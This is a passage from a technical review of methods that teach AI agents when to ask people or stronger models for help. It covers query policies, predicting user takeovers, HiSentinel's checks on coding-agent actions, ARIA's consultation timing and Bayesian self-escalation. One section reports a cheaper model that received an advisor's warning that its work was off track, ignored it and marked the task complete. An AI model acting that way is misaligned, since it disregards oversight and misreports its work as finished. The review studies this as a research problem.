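The learned policy did about nine percentage points better than random asking and almost as well as the teacher, but the map contributed nothing to this result. When Nguyen and colleagues trained the agent on conditions 2, 3 and 4 alone, it completed 51.9% of tasks in familiar homes and 35.5% in new ones. With only conditions 1 and 5, it completed 30.7% and 5.6%, about the same as never asking. The agent can check conditions 2 to 4 for itself, so a designer could have applied them directly without training a query policy.

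The researchers blame the small number of homes and a mismatch between training and use. Late in training, the agent has memorized the training tasks and rarely strays from the path, so conditions 1 and 5 rarely hold and the agent learns not to ask.

Rules also depend on their author's guesses. With natural logarithms, six equally likely actions have an entropy of 1.79, so condition 2 counts any entropy above 0.79 as confusion. An agent that gives three actions probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% has an entropy of 0.80 and would ask, even though it clearly prefers one of them. With only conditions 1 and 5, using a distance limit of 4 meters instead of 8 raised success in familiar homes from 30.7% to 39.5%. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their teacher may not be optimal, and that other settings gave a teacher that was more successful but harder to imitate. An agent that copies the teacher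 perfectly also copies its bad guesses, so the comparison with random asking is better evidence than the agent's agreement with the teacher.

### Predicting when a user will step in

People who supervise an agent produce labels without extra work, because each takeover marks a moment when someone thought the agent needed help. For *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 400 sessions in which 20 people used a browser agent. Each person did ten standard tasks, such as searching for jobs, and ten of their own choice. The agent proposed one action at a time, and the user could let it continue, pause it or take over. Users stepped in to correct mistakes, add preferences they had not stated, and handle awkward page elements such as dropdown menus.

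The researchers grouped users by how often they stepped in, how much they did themselves, how late they stepped in and whether they gave control back:

- Hands-off users rarely stepped in.
- Hands-on users stepped in often and alternated with the agent.
- Collaborative users stepped in selectively, usually earlier in the task, and returned control.
- Takeover users stepped in rarely and late, then tended to finish the task themselves.

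The same action can therefore get a different label depending on which user was watching. A hands-off user who does nothing may approve of the agent's action or may not be paying attention. Guo and colleagues excluded hands-off users because they provided no interventions to learn from. The remaining data had 1,247 steps for training and 251 for testing, and users intervened at about one step in seven.

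They then trained Gemma 27B, an open-weight model from Google, to output either "ask user" or "continue" at each step, given the session history, a screenshot, the page structure and the agent's proposed action. In the table, precision is the share of predicted interventions that happened, and recall is the share of actual interventions that the model predicted.

| Model | Step accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Timing score |
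|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 85.3% | none | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Always ask | 14.7% | 14.7% | 100% | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 27B before training | 23.9% | 15.4% | 91.9% | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 27B after training | 85.3% | 50.0% | 21.6% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 68.1% | 17.9% | 32.4% | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, two examples and reasoning | 64.1% | 22.1% | 56.8% | 0.32 | 0.24 |

Training raised Gemma's accuracy by 61.4 percentage points, but only to the level of a rule that never asks. The untrained model scored so low because it asked at almost every step. The test steps included 37 interventions. The trained model's figures correspond to 16 predicted interventions, of which 8 were right, so the hits and false alarms cancel out in the accuracy score. The F-score (F1) is more informative here, and Gemini scored slightly higher on it without any training on these sessions.

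The timing score penalizes false alarms more the further they come before the real intervention. For each intervention, the formula is

σ(c − 0.2 Σ d²) / σ(1), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)),

where c is 1 if the model predicted the intervention at exactly the right step and 0 otherwise, and d is the number of steps by which a false alarm came too early. A correct prediction without false alarms scores 1. With one false alarm two steps early, it scores 0.75. The formula as printed would give 0.68 to a model that never asks, but the reported score is 0, so the actual calculation presumably treats missed interventions differently.

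Guo and colleagues also put such models into a live browser agent, which asked the user for help only when its model predicted an intervention. Sixteen people tried it, including four of the 20 who had used the earlier version. Across six questions, their ratings were on average 36.8% better than the original group's. Agreement that the agent had saved time rose from 4.05 to 5.25 out of 7.

This result doesn't show that the agent asked at the right moments. Users of the earlier version had to keep watching the agent, and the study didn't test a version that asked equally often at random steps. Users may simply have preferred fewer interruptions, and the low recall in the recorded sessions makes this explanation more plausible.

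### AIM's model of the person

AIM, the method from *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, also tries to learn when an expert would step in. The expert supervises the first two runs and takes over when necessary. After that, the agent chooses when to ask using a learned proxy value function, which estimates how likely the expert is to intervene.

The score gets direct labels only from states where the expert acted. For states where the expert watched and did nothing, the target is γ times the highest score in the next state. If that score is 0.8 and γ is 0.99, the target is 0.792.

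In a grid world of four rooms with doors, agents trained with AIM reached the goal in 63% of test runs after about 400 steps of expert involvement. The figure was 42% for ThriftyDAgger and 38% for EnsembleDAgger, each after 2,000 steps, and 78% for the expert itself. In the driving simulator, new agents trained only on the expert actions AIM had requested did about as well as agents trained on data from an expert who watched all the time.

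AIM assumes that a person steps in when the agent's action differs from their own by more than a set limit. The network that acted as the expert followed exactly this rule in the first two runs, so the experiments can't show whether people follow it.

### Stalled progress and late takeovers

Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, tested a similar assumption on real people. Eight participants supervised a simulated robot arm while it learned three tasks, and could take over with a hand controller. The researchers trained a reference model for each task to estimate the value V of every state, which rises as the robot gets closer to success. They could then compare two explanations for an intervention. One was that the robot's current action was poor. The other was a lack of recent progress, measured as

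V(current state) − V(state k steps earlier).

They chose k and the threshold for "too little progress" by testing many combinations on the participants' data. The predictors performed as follows on held-out interventions.

| Predictor | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at the participants' average rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Poor current action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Lack of recent progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |

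Lack of progress was the better predictor on both measures, which is evidence against models like AIM's that use only the current action. It was still a weak predictor, because more than four in five of the interventions it predicted did not happen. According to the study's description, participants stepped in when they judged the robot unsuccessful or too slow to make progress. If they were instructed to do this, the instructions partly explain the finding. A robot facing a new task also has no reference model for measuring its progress.

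Participants' help was often poor. According to the reference model, reaching the goal took on average 3.2 times as many steps as necessary after their corrections, compared with 1.9 times for demonstrations. In about 30% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from success than it was when the person stepped in. An intervention is therefore evidence that a person was dissatisfied, but not that the help improved the outcome. Teegavarapu and colleagues use corrections mainly as hints about what the robot should try, and only weakly encourage it to copy them.

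A person who reacts to stalled progress also takes over some time after the mistake. *Fighting Failures with FIRE* (2020) points out that even an attentive supervisor needs time to react. If a robot acts ten times a second and the supervisor takes 1.5 seconds to respond, the takeover begins 15 steps late. A classifier trained on the moment of takeover may then learn to ask for help after a cup has fallen rather than when the grip begins to slip.

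*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) reports that such delays can make the trained agent significantly worse. During a longer delay, the robot passes through more states before the takeover, so it is harder to tell which action caused the takeover. The paper's method uses the timing and location of many interventions to infer which earlier actions caused them, without penalizing harmless actions nearby. It needs some information about how long each delay was.

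### Waiting to see what happens

Labelling in hindsight avoids the problem of reaction time, because the steps are labelled after the attempt ends. *Help, Anna!* (Nguyen and Daumé, 2019) used this method in a harder version of the navigation task, in which the agent can ask for help only near simulated assistants scattered through the home. The teacher marks a step as "lost" if the agent never got closer to its target afterwards. It also marks steps where the agent was unsure and its preferred move was wrong. The agent should ask at any marked step, unless it has already asked in the same place.

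In new homes, the agent that learned when to ask completed 47.5% of tasks with 5.8 requests per task. An agent that asked at random completed 37.1% with 6.8 requests, and one that asked after every five steps completed 34.4% with 7.1. In familiar homes, the learned policy was only one percentage point better than asking every five steps. The test setup made the agent's behavior vary from run to run, but the researchers report that their conclusions held in repeat tests without this variation.

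The "lost" label shows that the agent made no progress, but not that help would have led to any. This matters little in the simulator, where an assistant's directions always lead closer to a goal if the agent follows them correctly, but most experts' help isn't guaranteed to work.

### HiSentinel

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When and How to Intervene*, applied hindsight to coding agents, whose mistakes may not show until many steps later. Their system, HiSentinel, checks each action after the agent proposes it and before the computer runs it. It has three options:

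- **Allow:** the action goes ahead unchanged.
- **Redirect:** HiSentinel blocks the action and explains the problem, and the agent proposes another.
- **Hard pause:** the agent stops and asks a person for missing information, permission or a preference.

Only a hard pause sends a query to a person. In a redirect, HiSentinel itself provides the advice, although it is far smaller than the agents it advises.

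The training data consist of 6,923 decision points, mostly from recorded coding sessions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 labeled them using written guidelines, with access to what happened next. It had to judge whether the problem threatened the task, whether the agent was already recovering, and what an intervention would have prevented. Although the model had this hindsight, human reviewers rejected 570 of its 2,252 proposed interventions (25%), often because the agent could recover or was already doing so.

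Moments that call for a hard pause are rare in ordinary recordings, so the researchers added cases in which a coding agent had asked a real user a necessary question, and removed the question and everything after it. These examples teach HiSentinel to recognize situations in which agents already ask, but they can't include cases in which an agent should have asked and didn't.

HiSentinel has to decide whether to intervene without seeing the future, so its training uses two models. A teacher with 30 billion parameters receives the recorded future and estimates the probability that an intervention is worthwhile. A student with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters receives only the prefix: the task, the history so far and the proposed action. The student learns from the labels. It also learns to match the teacher's probability on examples where the teacher is right and seeing the future made it more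 confident in the right answer. For example, if the label calls for an intervention and the teacher's probability is 80% with the future and 60% without it, the student learns to match the 80%. If the teacher's probability were 60% with the future and 70% without it, the student would learn only from the label.

The researchers tested the larger student with three coding agents on two benchmarks. They used the 50 real software problems in SWE-bench Verified Mini and 100 tasks from Ask or Assume, which removes essential details from each task. A language model with access to the missing details played the user. The table gives the share of tasks solved.

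| Coding agent | SWE-bench, alone | SWE-bench, HiSentinel | Ask or Assume, alone | Ask or Assume, HiSentinel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 30% | 44% | 23% | 33% |
| Devstral Small 2 | 20% | 30% | 19% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 66% | 58% | 61% |

All six results improved, but computation increased. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, tokens per task rose by 58% on SWE-bench and 74% on Ask or Assume. On SWE-bench with Qwen3-Coder, Zhao and colleagues judged 109 of HiSentinel's 242 interventions helpful, 106 neutral and 27 harmful. Eight tasks that had failed without HiSentinel succeeded with it, and one that had succeeded without it failed.

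The evidence that the teacher's view of the future matters is weaker. Qwen3-Coder solved 22 of the 50 tasks with the full method, 18 when the teacher could not see the future and 17 with no teacher at all. But it also solved only 18 when HiSentinel reused stored computations between steps, a change meant only to save work. This reuse changed 13 of HiSentinel's decisions on 896 identical inputs. A difference of four tasks can therefore come from very small changes to the system.

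### What one recorded outcome leaves out

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that each of their labels is a judgment based on the one continuation that happened. Suppose an agent edits the wrong file and later fails. In hindsight, the edit looks like the moment to ask for help, but the agent might have failed anyway at a later step. To measure the value of asking, someone would have to run the task from that point both with and without help, much as Fu and colleagues did for single tokens in R2R.

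In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) compared whole tasks with and without interventions. They trained a small language model, called a critic, on recorded steps, each labeled with the final outcome of its run. On new tasks, the critic distinguished failing runs from successful ones with an AUC of 0.94. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning.

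Accurate predictions did not make the interventions useful. On HotPotQA, a question-answering test, even the least harmful version of the intervention lowered MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to 38.5%. On ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, the best version raised Qwen-3-8B's success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

The reason is that an intervention can rescue a failing run but also disrupt one that would have succeeded. If the agent fails a share f of tasks without interventions, and interventions rescue a share r of those and disrupt a share d of the rest, the success rate changes by

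f × r − (1 − f) × d.

In a pilot with 50 ALFWorld tasks, f was about 89%, r about 12% and d about 56%. The formula gives 0.107 − 0.062, a gain of about 4.5 percentage points. If the agent failed only half its tasks and r and d stayed the same, the result would be 0.06 − 0.28, a loss of 22 points. Interventions help only when f exceeds d/(r + d), which is 82% here.

The critic's warnings contained no new information, so an expert who supplies a missing fact would probably rescue more runs and disrupt fewer. HiSentinel's advice was also more specific than the critic's, and its labels applied to single steps instead of whole runs, which may explain its better results. But r and d can't be calculated from a set of recorded outcomes, however accurately a model predicts those outcomes. Vasudev and colleagues therefore recommend running about 50 tasks both with and without the critic before deploying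 it.

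## Learning from task success minus the cost of asking

A query policy can learn without labels showing when it should ask. After each run it receives a score, usually the task's success minus a penalty for each query. The policy with the highest average score asks wherever help raises the chance of success by more than the penalty, which extends the break-even rule to a whole run. If help disrupts a run that would have succeeded, the score falls, so the policy can learn to avoid such queries. A classifier trained only to predict failure gets no information about how help affects the outcome.

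### ARIA's contact points and table

*Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) introduces ARIA, a controller that decides when a cheaper language model should consult a stronger one. The cheaper model, Gemini 3 Flash, carries out the whole task. The stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reads the task and everything that has happened so far, then recommends next steps. It can't use tools or submit an answer. Training leaves both models unchanged.

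ARIA makes a decision at three kinds of contact point: before the cheaper model's next instruction, when progress has stalled and the workflow is about to replan, and just before the final answer. It can approve up to four consultations per task. At each contact point, it reduces the situation to three facts:

| Fact | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Progress | first contact point; second or third; any later one; final delivery |
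| Latest output | none; no error; error |
| Earlier advice | yes; no |

This gives 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 states. For each state, a table holds the average scores after consulting and after staying silent. ARIA picks the action with the higher average and stays silent in a tie. The states leave out the cheaper model's own confidence, because language models are poor judges of their own mistakes. They also leave out most of what a human supervisor would look at. A run without error messages may still be following a wrong plan, and ARIA can't distinguish it from a good run.

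### One update by hand

The score for a run is

G = Y − κN,

where Y is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails, N is the number of consultations, and κ is the price of each. Sowietzki and colleagues set κ so that consulting at every contact point would cost about a tenth of a solved task. On SWE-bench's software problems, one consultation cost $0.0490 on average and consulting throughout cost $0.1663 per task. The price was therefore 0.10 × 0.0490/0.1663 ≈ 0.0295. Leaving aside its effect on later consultations, advice is worth buying if it raises the chance of success by about three percentage points.

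ARIA learns by Monte Carlo control, which updates the table only after a run ends. It scores each decision as the final success minus the cost of all consultations from that decision on. Suppose the cheaper model gets advice early in a task, continues alone for a while, gets advice again just before delivery, and succeeds. The early decision to consult scores 1 − 2 × 0.0295 = 0.941. The later one scores 1 − 0.0295 = 0.9705, because the first consultation came before it.

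Each entry in the table is the average of all the values its decisions have received. If consulting in that delivery state had averaged 0.60 over nine earlier visits, the new average is

(9 × 0.60 + 0.9705)/10 = 0.637.

If the next run also consults in this state but fails, that decision gets −0.0295 and the average drops to 0.576. ARIA would still consult there as long as the average for not consulting was lower.

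During training, ARIA sometimes picks an action at random, because otherwise a few unlucky runs could make it stop consulting in some state for good, even if consulting were the better choice there. The chance of a random choice starts at 40% and falls to 10% over the first 110 runs. In the tests, ARIA always follows the table.

### Success and cost on three benchmarks

Sowietzki and colleagues tested ARIA on SWE-bench Verified, command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, and telecom customer-service conversations from τ²-bench. They trained separate controllers for each benchmark. The table shows the share of tasks solved and, in brackets, the cost of one pass through the test set.

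| Who or what decides when to consult | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (cheaper model alone) | 18.0% ($11.48) | 21.3% ($9.76) | 72.5% ($5.07) |
| Chance | 28.0% ($17.33) | 30.7% ($22.25) | 85.8% ($8.24) |
| The workflow's own language model | 29.3% ($15.77) | 30.0% ($18.47) | 87.5% ($6.16) |
| Every contact point, up to four | 34.0% ($21.39) | 35.3% ($27.94) | 87.5% ($9.01) |
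| Fixed start, finish and stall triggers | 41.3% ($21.50) | 34.7% ($27.47) | 83.3% ($7.13) |
| ARIA | 48.0% ($22.09) | 34.7% ($24.93) | 93.3% ($7.77) |
| Nobody (stronger model alone) | 62.0% ($45.90) | 51.3% ($60.99) | 98.3% ($22.50) |

The comparison with chance is the best evidence that timing matters. On SWE-bench, ARIA consulted 2.78 times per task and the random rule 2.53 times, yet ARIA solved 20 percentage points more tasks. The fixed triggers consulted 2.75 times and came within 7 points of ARIA. On Terminal-Bench the two tied, though ARIA cost 9% less, and each solved 12 attempts that the other failed. Sowietzki and colleagues suggest that learned timing helps less there because the tasks have less in common. On τ²-bench ARIA beat the random rule by 7.5 points, but the random rule consulted only 88% as often.

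The test sets were small, with 50 tasks for SWE-bench, 50 for Terminal-Bench and 40 for τ²-bench. Each method attempted every task three times. ARIA's lead over the fixed triggers on SWE-bench is 10 successes in 150 attempts, and could easily shrink on a different set of 50 tasks. Its lead over random timing is 30 successes, which is much less likely to be due to chance.

The workflow's own language model consulted the expert only 0.41 times per SWE-bench task, and 77% of those requests came in the last third of the run.

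When ARIA consulted differed between benchmarks. On SWE-bench, 53.5% of its consultations came just before delivery, while on τ²-bench, 82.2% came between the fourth contact point and delivery. Three controllers trained separately on SWE-bench disagreed about 7 of the 17 states compared, so 150 runs were not enough to produce a consistent choice for every state. But all three consulted before delivering work that showed no errors. The random choices made during training support this, since consulting in that state without earlier advice raised the success rate by an estimated 54 percentage points (95% interval 15 to 85).

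### The share of the gap recovered

Success rates alone don't show whether advice was a good use of money. Sowietzki and colleagues therefore compare two shares. The share of the gap recovered is

(method's success − cheaper model's success) / (stronger model's success − cheaper model's success).

The cost share is the same fraction with costs in place of success rates. Excess recovery is the first minus the second. For ARIA on SWE-bench:

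- Gap recovered: (48.0 − 18.0)/(62.0 − 18.0) = 68.2%
- Cost share: (22.09 − 11.48)/(45.90 − 11.48) = 30.8%
- Excess recovery: 0.682 − 0.308 = 0.37

Giving a random 30.8% of the tasks to the stronger model would, on average, cost the same and recover 30.8% of the gap, so its excess recovery would be zero. The fixed triggers scored 0.24. ARIA had the highest score in the main comparison on both benchmarks, with 0.15 on Terminal-Bench and 0.65 on τ²-bench.

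A method can have a high success rate and still score poorly. AutoMix has the cheaper model attempt each task and check its own answer, then sends doubtful tasks to the stronger model. AutoMix solved 52.0% of the SWE-bench tasks but cost $59.68, more than using the stronger model for every task, and its excess recovery was −0.63.

But excess recovery alone doesn't determine which method to use. When Sowietzki and colleagues allowed ten consultations per task and used one at every opportunity, success on SWE-bench rose to 54.7% at a cost of about $27.81. Excess recovery was 0.36, almost the same as ARIA's. Compared with ARIA, each additional solved task cost about $1.70. ARIA's own price implies that a solved task is worth 0.1663/0.10 = $1.66, and at that value the two methods are about equally good. For anyone who values a solved task at more than a few dollars, consulting at every opportunity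 is the better choice.

### Ignored advice

ARIA controls when the cheaper model receives advice, but the model can ignore it. Sowietzki and colleagues used a language model to identify the main cause of each failed run. On SWE-bench, poor checking of the work was the main cause of 86% of failures when the cheaper model worked alone, 68% with randomly timed advice and 34% with ARIA. Ignored advice was the main cause of 16% of failures with random timing and 58% with ARIA.

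Part of this increase arises because every other cause accounts for a larger share of failures once checking failures become rarer. But the number of failures from ignored advice also grew, from about 16 with random timing to about 45 with ARIA, probably because ARIA gave most of its advice just before delivery, when the cheaper model was about to declare the task finished. The model ignored 36–40% of advice at that stage, more than at any other.

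Human reviewers checked a sample of 40 failed runs. In every sampled run where the advisor's last message warned that the work was off track, the cheaper model received the warning, corrected nothing, and marked the task complete. The reviewers agreed with the language model about the main cause of failure in 35 of the 40 runs, but in only 7 of the 10 runs with ARIA, so the 58% figure is approximate.

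Better timing can't stop the model from ignoring advice. The averages in ARIA's table already include runs in which it did so, and consulting before delivery still did better. Getting more from the same advice would require changing how the cheaper model responds to it. On τ²-bench, where the model ignored less than 7% of the advice, such a change had little to gain.

### Learning robot help requests from recordings

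ARIA learned by asking at random moments, which is acceptable when the expert is a computer program but would tire a person. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, avoided new interruptions by training on 134 recorded simulator episodes in which a robot explored tunnels and got stuck in narrow passages and dead ends. A remote operator could help by placing a waypoint, a spot on the map for the robot to drive to. The researchers added variety by generating more waypoints with a model of how 27 novice and expert operators behaved in an earlier study.

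At each step, the robot either continues or sends an alert. The reward depends on the area it explores:

| What happens | Reward |
|---|---|
| The robot explores new ground | +1 |
| The robot explores no new ground | −1 |
| Alert, the operator helps, and the explored area grows by A | 1 + 10/(1 + e^(−A)) |
| Alert, the operator helps, but there is no progress | −1 |
| Alert, no help, and the robot makes progress anyway | −1 |
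| Alert, no help, and the robot stays stuck | +1 |

An alert that leads to progress earns a reward of between 6 and 11, far more than a step of progress without help. There is no separate penalty for each alert. The reward credits help with any progress that follows it, even if the robot would have freed itself. To check whether the help caused the progress, Jiang and colleagues replayed 40 situations with and without the operator's waypoint. The robot explored 7.7 m² more with the waypoint, so it usually did help, at least in the simulator.

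The robot learns Q(s, a), the expected future reward for taking action a in state s, from these recordings. Suppose the recordings contain few alerts on open ground, and the network happens to overestimate their value there. Ordinary Q-learning assumes that the robot will later take whichever action has the highest estimated value, so the error spreads to the estimates for earlier steps. Because the robot learns only from recordings, it can't correct the error by trying the alert, as it could if it were still practicing.

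Conservative Q-learning adds a penalty for high estimates that the recordings don't support. In its standard form, the penalty is

ln[exp Q(s, alert) + exp Q(s, continue)] − Q(s, recorded action).

If the estimates are 8 for an alert and 3 for continuing, the penalty is about 5 when the recorded robot continued and close to 0 when it sent an alert. Training therefore lowers the estimated value of an alert unless the recordings contain alerts in similar situations.

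The same network also predicts how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make after help. Learning these predictions improves the features that Q uses, though the predictions don't directly decide when to send an alert. In simulated tests with novice operators, the explored area was 217 m² with the full method, 190 m² with fixed rules, and 206 m² with LinUCB, a simpler method that treats each decision on its own. Without the two predictions, Q-learning reached only 199 m². Adding back only the prediction of the robot's unaided progress raised this to 216 m², while adding back only the prediction about help raised it to 204 m². In these tests, planning over many steps beat LinUCB on explored area only when the network also learned to predict the robot's unaided progress.

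Jiang and colleagues then tested the policy on a real four-legged robot with 20 people, who also had to check objects the robot had detected. Each person did three ten-minute sessions.

| | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | none | 47% | 63% |
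| Workload score (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

With learned alerts, the robot explored 14% more and interrupted people 37% less than with fixed rules. Trust and the perceived usefulness of alerts did not differ significantly. Most participants were novices. The study also had no condition with equally few alerts at random times, so part of the benefit may have come from fewer interruptions.

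### Bayesian self-escalation

A language model can also hand over a task partway through an answer, once success looks unlikely. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) treats this as an optimal stopping problem. After each token, the agent updates its belief B, the probability that its finished answer would be right. It then either continues or permanently hands the task to a stronger model.

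The evidence is a signal such as the entropy of the agent's next-token probabilities. The agent multiplies the odds B/(1 − B) by how much more likely that signal is in runs that succeed than in runs that fail. A designer estimates this ratio beforehand from unassisted runs with known results. In Shaikh's simulation, a signal x between 0 and 1 has a ratio of ((1 − x)/x)². If the agent starts with a belief of 60%, its odds are 1.5. A signal of 0.6 has a ratio of 0.44, which lowers the odds to 0.67 and the belief to 40%. A second signal of 0.7 lowers the belief to 11%.

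A simple rule compares asking now with finishing alone. Let c be the cost of a query, q the expert's error rate and L the loss from a wrong answer, as in the break-even rule. Let k be the cost of each token and T the length of the answer. At token t, asking costs c + qL and finishing alone costs (T − t)k + (1 − B)L, so the agent should ask if

B < 1 − q − c/L + (T − t)k/L.

At the last token, this is exactly the break-even rule. With q = 0.10, c = 0.15, L = 1, k = 0.002 and T = 40, the threshold is 0.828 at the first token and 0.75 at the last.

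This comparison leaves out the option of writing one more token and then deciding. To include it, Shaikh works backward from the last token. At each earlier one, the lowest expected cost is

V(t, B) = min{c + qL, k + average of V(t + 1, B′)},

where B′ is the belief after the next signal. In the simulation, one more token costs only 0.002 and may settle the matter. The threshold therefore stays between 0.02 and 0.08 for most of the answer and jumps to 0.75 at the end. In the example above, the agent would continue even at a belief of 11%.

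The simple rule handed over 68% of tasks and got 93.4% of answers right. The optimal rule handed over 40% and got 96.0% right. But a constant threshold tuned by trial and error reached 95.8% with the same amount of computing, so varying the threshold over time gained almost nothing in this simulation.

Shaikh proved that the best policy always has this form, with one threshold per token and a query whenever the belief is at or below it. The proof makes several assumptions:

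- Once it is fixed whether the final answer will be right, the signals are independent of each other and all come from the same distribution.
- Any signal that can occur in a successful run can also occur in a failing one, and the reverse.
- The expert's error rate is the same however hard the task looks.
- The costs are known, the agent's belief is the true probability given its signals, and a handover is final.

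Under these assumptions, asking has the same expected cost at every belief, while the expected cost of continuing never rises as the belief rises, so the option with the lower expected cost can change only once. The thresholds can rise or fall over time. When Shaikh raised the token cost to 0.02, the threshold was close to 1 for the first 20 tokens, dropped to about 0.20 near token 37 and rose to 0.30 by token 39. Shaikh retracted an earlier draft's claim that thresholds always rise.

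Some of these assumptions don't hold for real models. Signals from neighboring tokens are correlated, and tasks that are hard for one model are usually hard for the other. Shaikh tested a small programming model with 1.5 billion parameters and a larger one with 7 billion on 257 tasks. The larger model failed 19% of all tasks, but 44% of those the small one failed. An agent that assumes the larger model will fail only 19% of the time will therefore overestimate the benefit of handing over its hardest tasks.

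This test used a constant threshold, so it provides no evidence about the time-varying rule. The system solved 74.7% of tasks, compared with 62.3% for the small model alone, and generated 2% fewer tokens because it abandoned failing answers early. However, the token count weights both models equally, although the larger model uses more computation per token. Asking early saves the most computation, but the belief was nearly useless at the start of an answer, with an AUC of 0.51, and reached 0.76 only at the end.

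Mistakes do the most damage when the agent is confident in them. When Shaikh gave 30% of the simulated failures the same signals as successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the agent asked less often because those answers looked correct. With the simple rule's threshold, the expected extra cost of a decision is at most L times the average error in the agent's belief. Lowering that limit requires better calibration, and adjusting the threshold is no substitute.

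### Training the working model itself to ask

ARIA does not retrain the cheaper model, so the model still tends to ignore advice. SWE-Protégé (2026) instead trains a small software-engineering model both to recognize when it needs a stronger one and to act on the guidance. *Learning to Ask* (Kim, Li and Lee, 2026) reports that this training imposes a hard penalty on runs that never consult the expert. The penalty ensures that the model practices asking, but it also makes solving a task alone score worse than solving it with an unnecessary query, whereas a penalty on each query would do the opposite.

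Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, used a reward that does charge for help. Their method, FlyBy, trains a model with 4 billion parameters to put short questions to one of three larger models, which don't see the original problem. The model first imitates examples in which a single question rescued a failed attempt. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

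r = 1{answer is correct} × (1 − λC),

where C is the cost of the attempt compared with others at the same problem, and λ sets how much cost matters. Under ARIA's score, a run that asks and fails does worse than one that fails without asking, so a model that rarely succeeds may learn to give up cheaply. Under FlyBy's, both get zero. The drawback is that the model has no reason to save money on problems it can't solve at all.

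The tests used 1,158 problems that the untrained model solved at most a quarter of the time. With eight attempts per problem, it solved 21.2% at least once. This rose to 36.4% after the imitation stage and 46.0% after reinforcement learning. An untrained model with 14 billion parameters reached 41.6% at 2.7 times the cost. Lee and colleagues also found that, at the points where the trained model chose to ask, asking raised the chance of success by 5.3 percentage points, while further thinking made almost no difference.

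A model trained this way can also change how it works depending on what help is available, as Singi and colleagues' penalty-trained agent did on the grid with a risky shortcut. ARIA, by contrast, can't change what the cheaper model does between consultations.

### Credit, exploration and a changing price

A score for the whole run doesn't show which query contributed to it. If a successful run contains one useful consultation and one useless one, ARIA credits both, and only averaging over many runs separates them. Averaging is feasible with 24 states and two actions, but much harder for a language model that can ask after any token. Kim and colleagues instead reward the text before and after the query separately. The text before it earns reward mainly for the right decision about whether to ask, and the text after it only for a correct final answer. They count asking as right if the small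 model solves the problem in at most 12 of 16 attempts without help. After training on this signal, the model asked for help on about 20% of problems in an easier mathematics test and 85% in a harder one. Before training, it had asked more often on easier problems than on harder ones.

This signal measures whether the model needs help but not whether the help would work. *RelayLLM* (2026) describes a reward that also separates problems the small model can solve only with help from those it can't solve even with help, and *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) describes one that scores each question directly. The most accurate method would be to run the stronger model from every point in a task, but Lei and Huang (2026) point out in *TACIT-Switch* that this would take many extra runs. They instead run each model once per task from the start. Where only the stronger model succeeds, a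 teacher marks the range of steps in which a handover might have helped. This takes fewer runs but again requires labels for when to ask.

Exploration was cheap for ARIA. Each SWE-bench controller trained on about 150 runs, which would cost roughly $66 at the rate of the test runs. Singi and colleagues' penalty-trained agents each made about 70,000 calls to the expert. Jiang and colleagues' robot made no new requests during training, but it can't learn about kinds of help that are missing from the recordings. Shaikh's agent learns its belief only from unassisted runs, so it needs no queries. But it never observes what help achieves and has to rely on an assumed error rate for the expert.

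The methods also differ in what must be recalculated when the cost of asking changes. In Shaikh's method, the belief doesn't depend on the cost, so a designer only has to recalculate the thresholds. In Lei and Huang's method, the cost likewise affects only the final threshold. ARIA's table depends on the cost, but Sowietzki and colleagues could recalculate the table from the stored training runs. When they raised the cost of consulting throughout a task from 0.10 to 0.50 of the value of a solved task, consultations on SWE-bench fell from 2.78 to 1.55 per task and success fell from 48.0% to 29.3%. The stored runs came from a controller trained at the old cost, so they may contain too few examples of the situations that a controller that consults less often would meet.

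FlyBy and the robot would need retraining, because their network weights reflect the old rewards. Lee and colleagues found that FlyBy still solved more problems per dollar than the alternatives over a wide range of prices, but a model trained at one price may ask too often or too rarely at another. Even a correct price per query can omit some of the cost of asking. ARIA's consultations on SWE-bench, at $0.049 each, account for only about two thirds of its additional cost over the cheaper model alone. The rest probably came from extra work the cheaper model did after receiving advice, which ARIA's score omits.

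## When to hand over control and when to take it back

A query policy can correctly identify a run that needs help and still ask at the wrong moment. An expert who takes over too early spends time on steps the agent could have done alone, but if the expert waits too long, the agent may already have dropped the cup. Timing also matters for advice, as ARIA's consultations just before delivery suggest, but handing over control also requires deciding when the agent should resume.

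### Detection delay, handover time and the cost of switching

Detection delay is the time from the start of a problem to the agent's request for help. Handover time is the time from that request until the expert is in control. Suppose a robot's grip on a cup starts to slip, and the cup will fall 3 seconds later. With a detection delay of 1 second and a handover time of 1.5 seconds, the expert has half a second to fix the grip. If the handover takes 2.5 seconds, the expert takes control after the cup has fallen.

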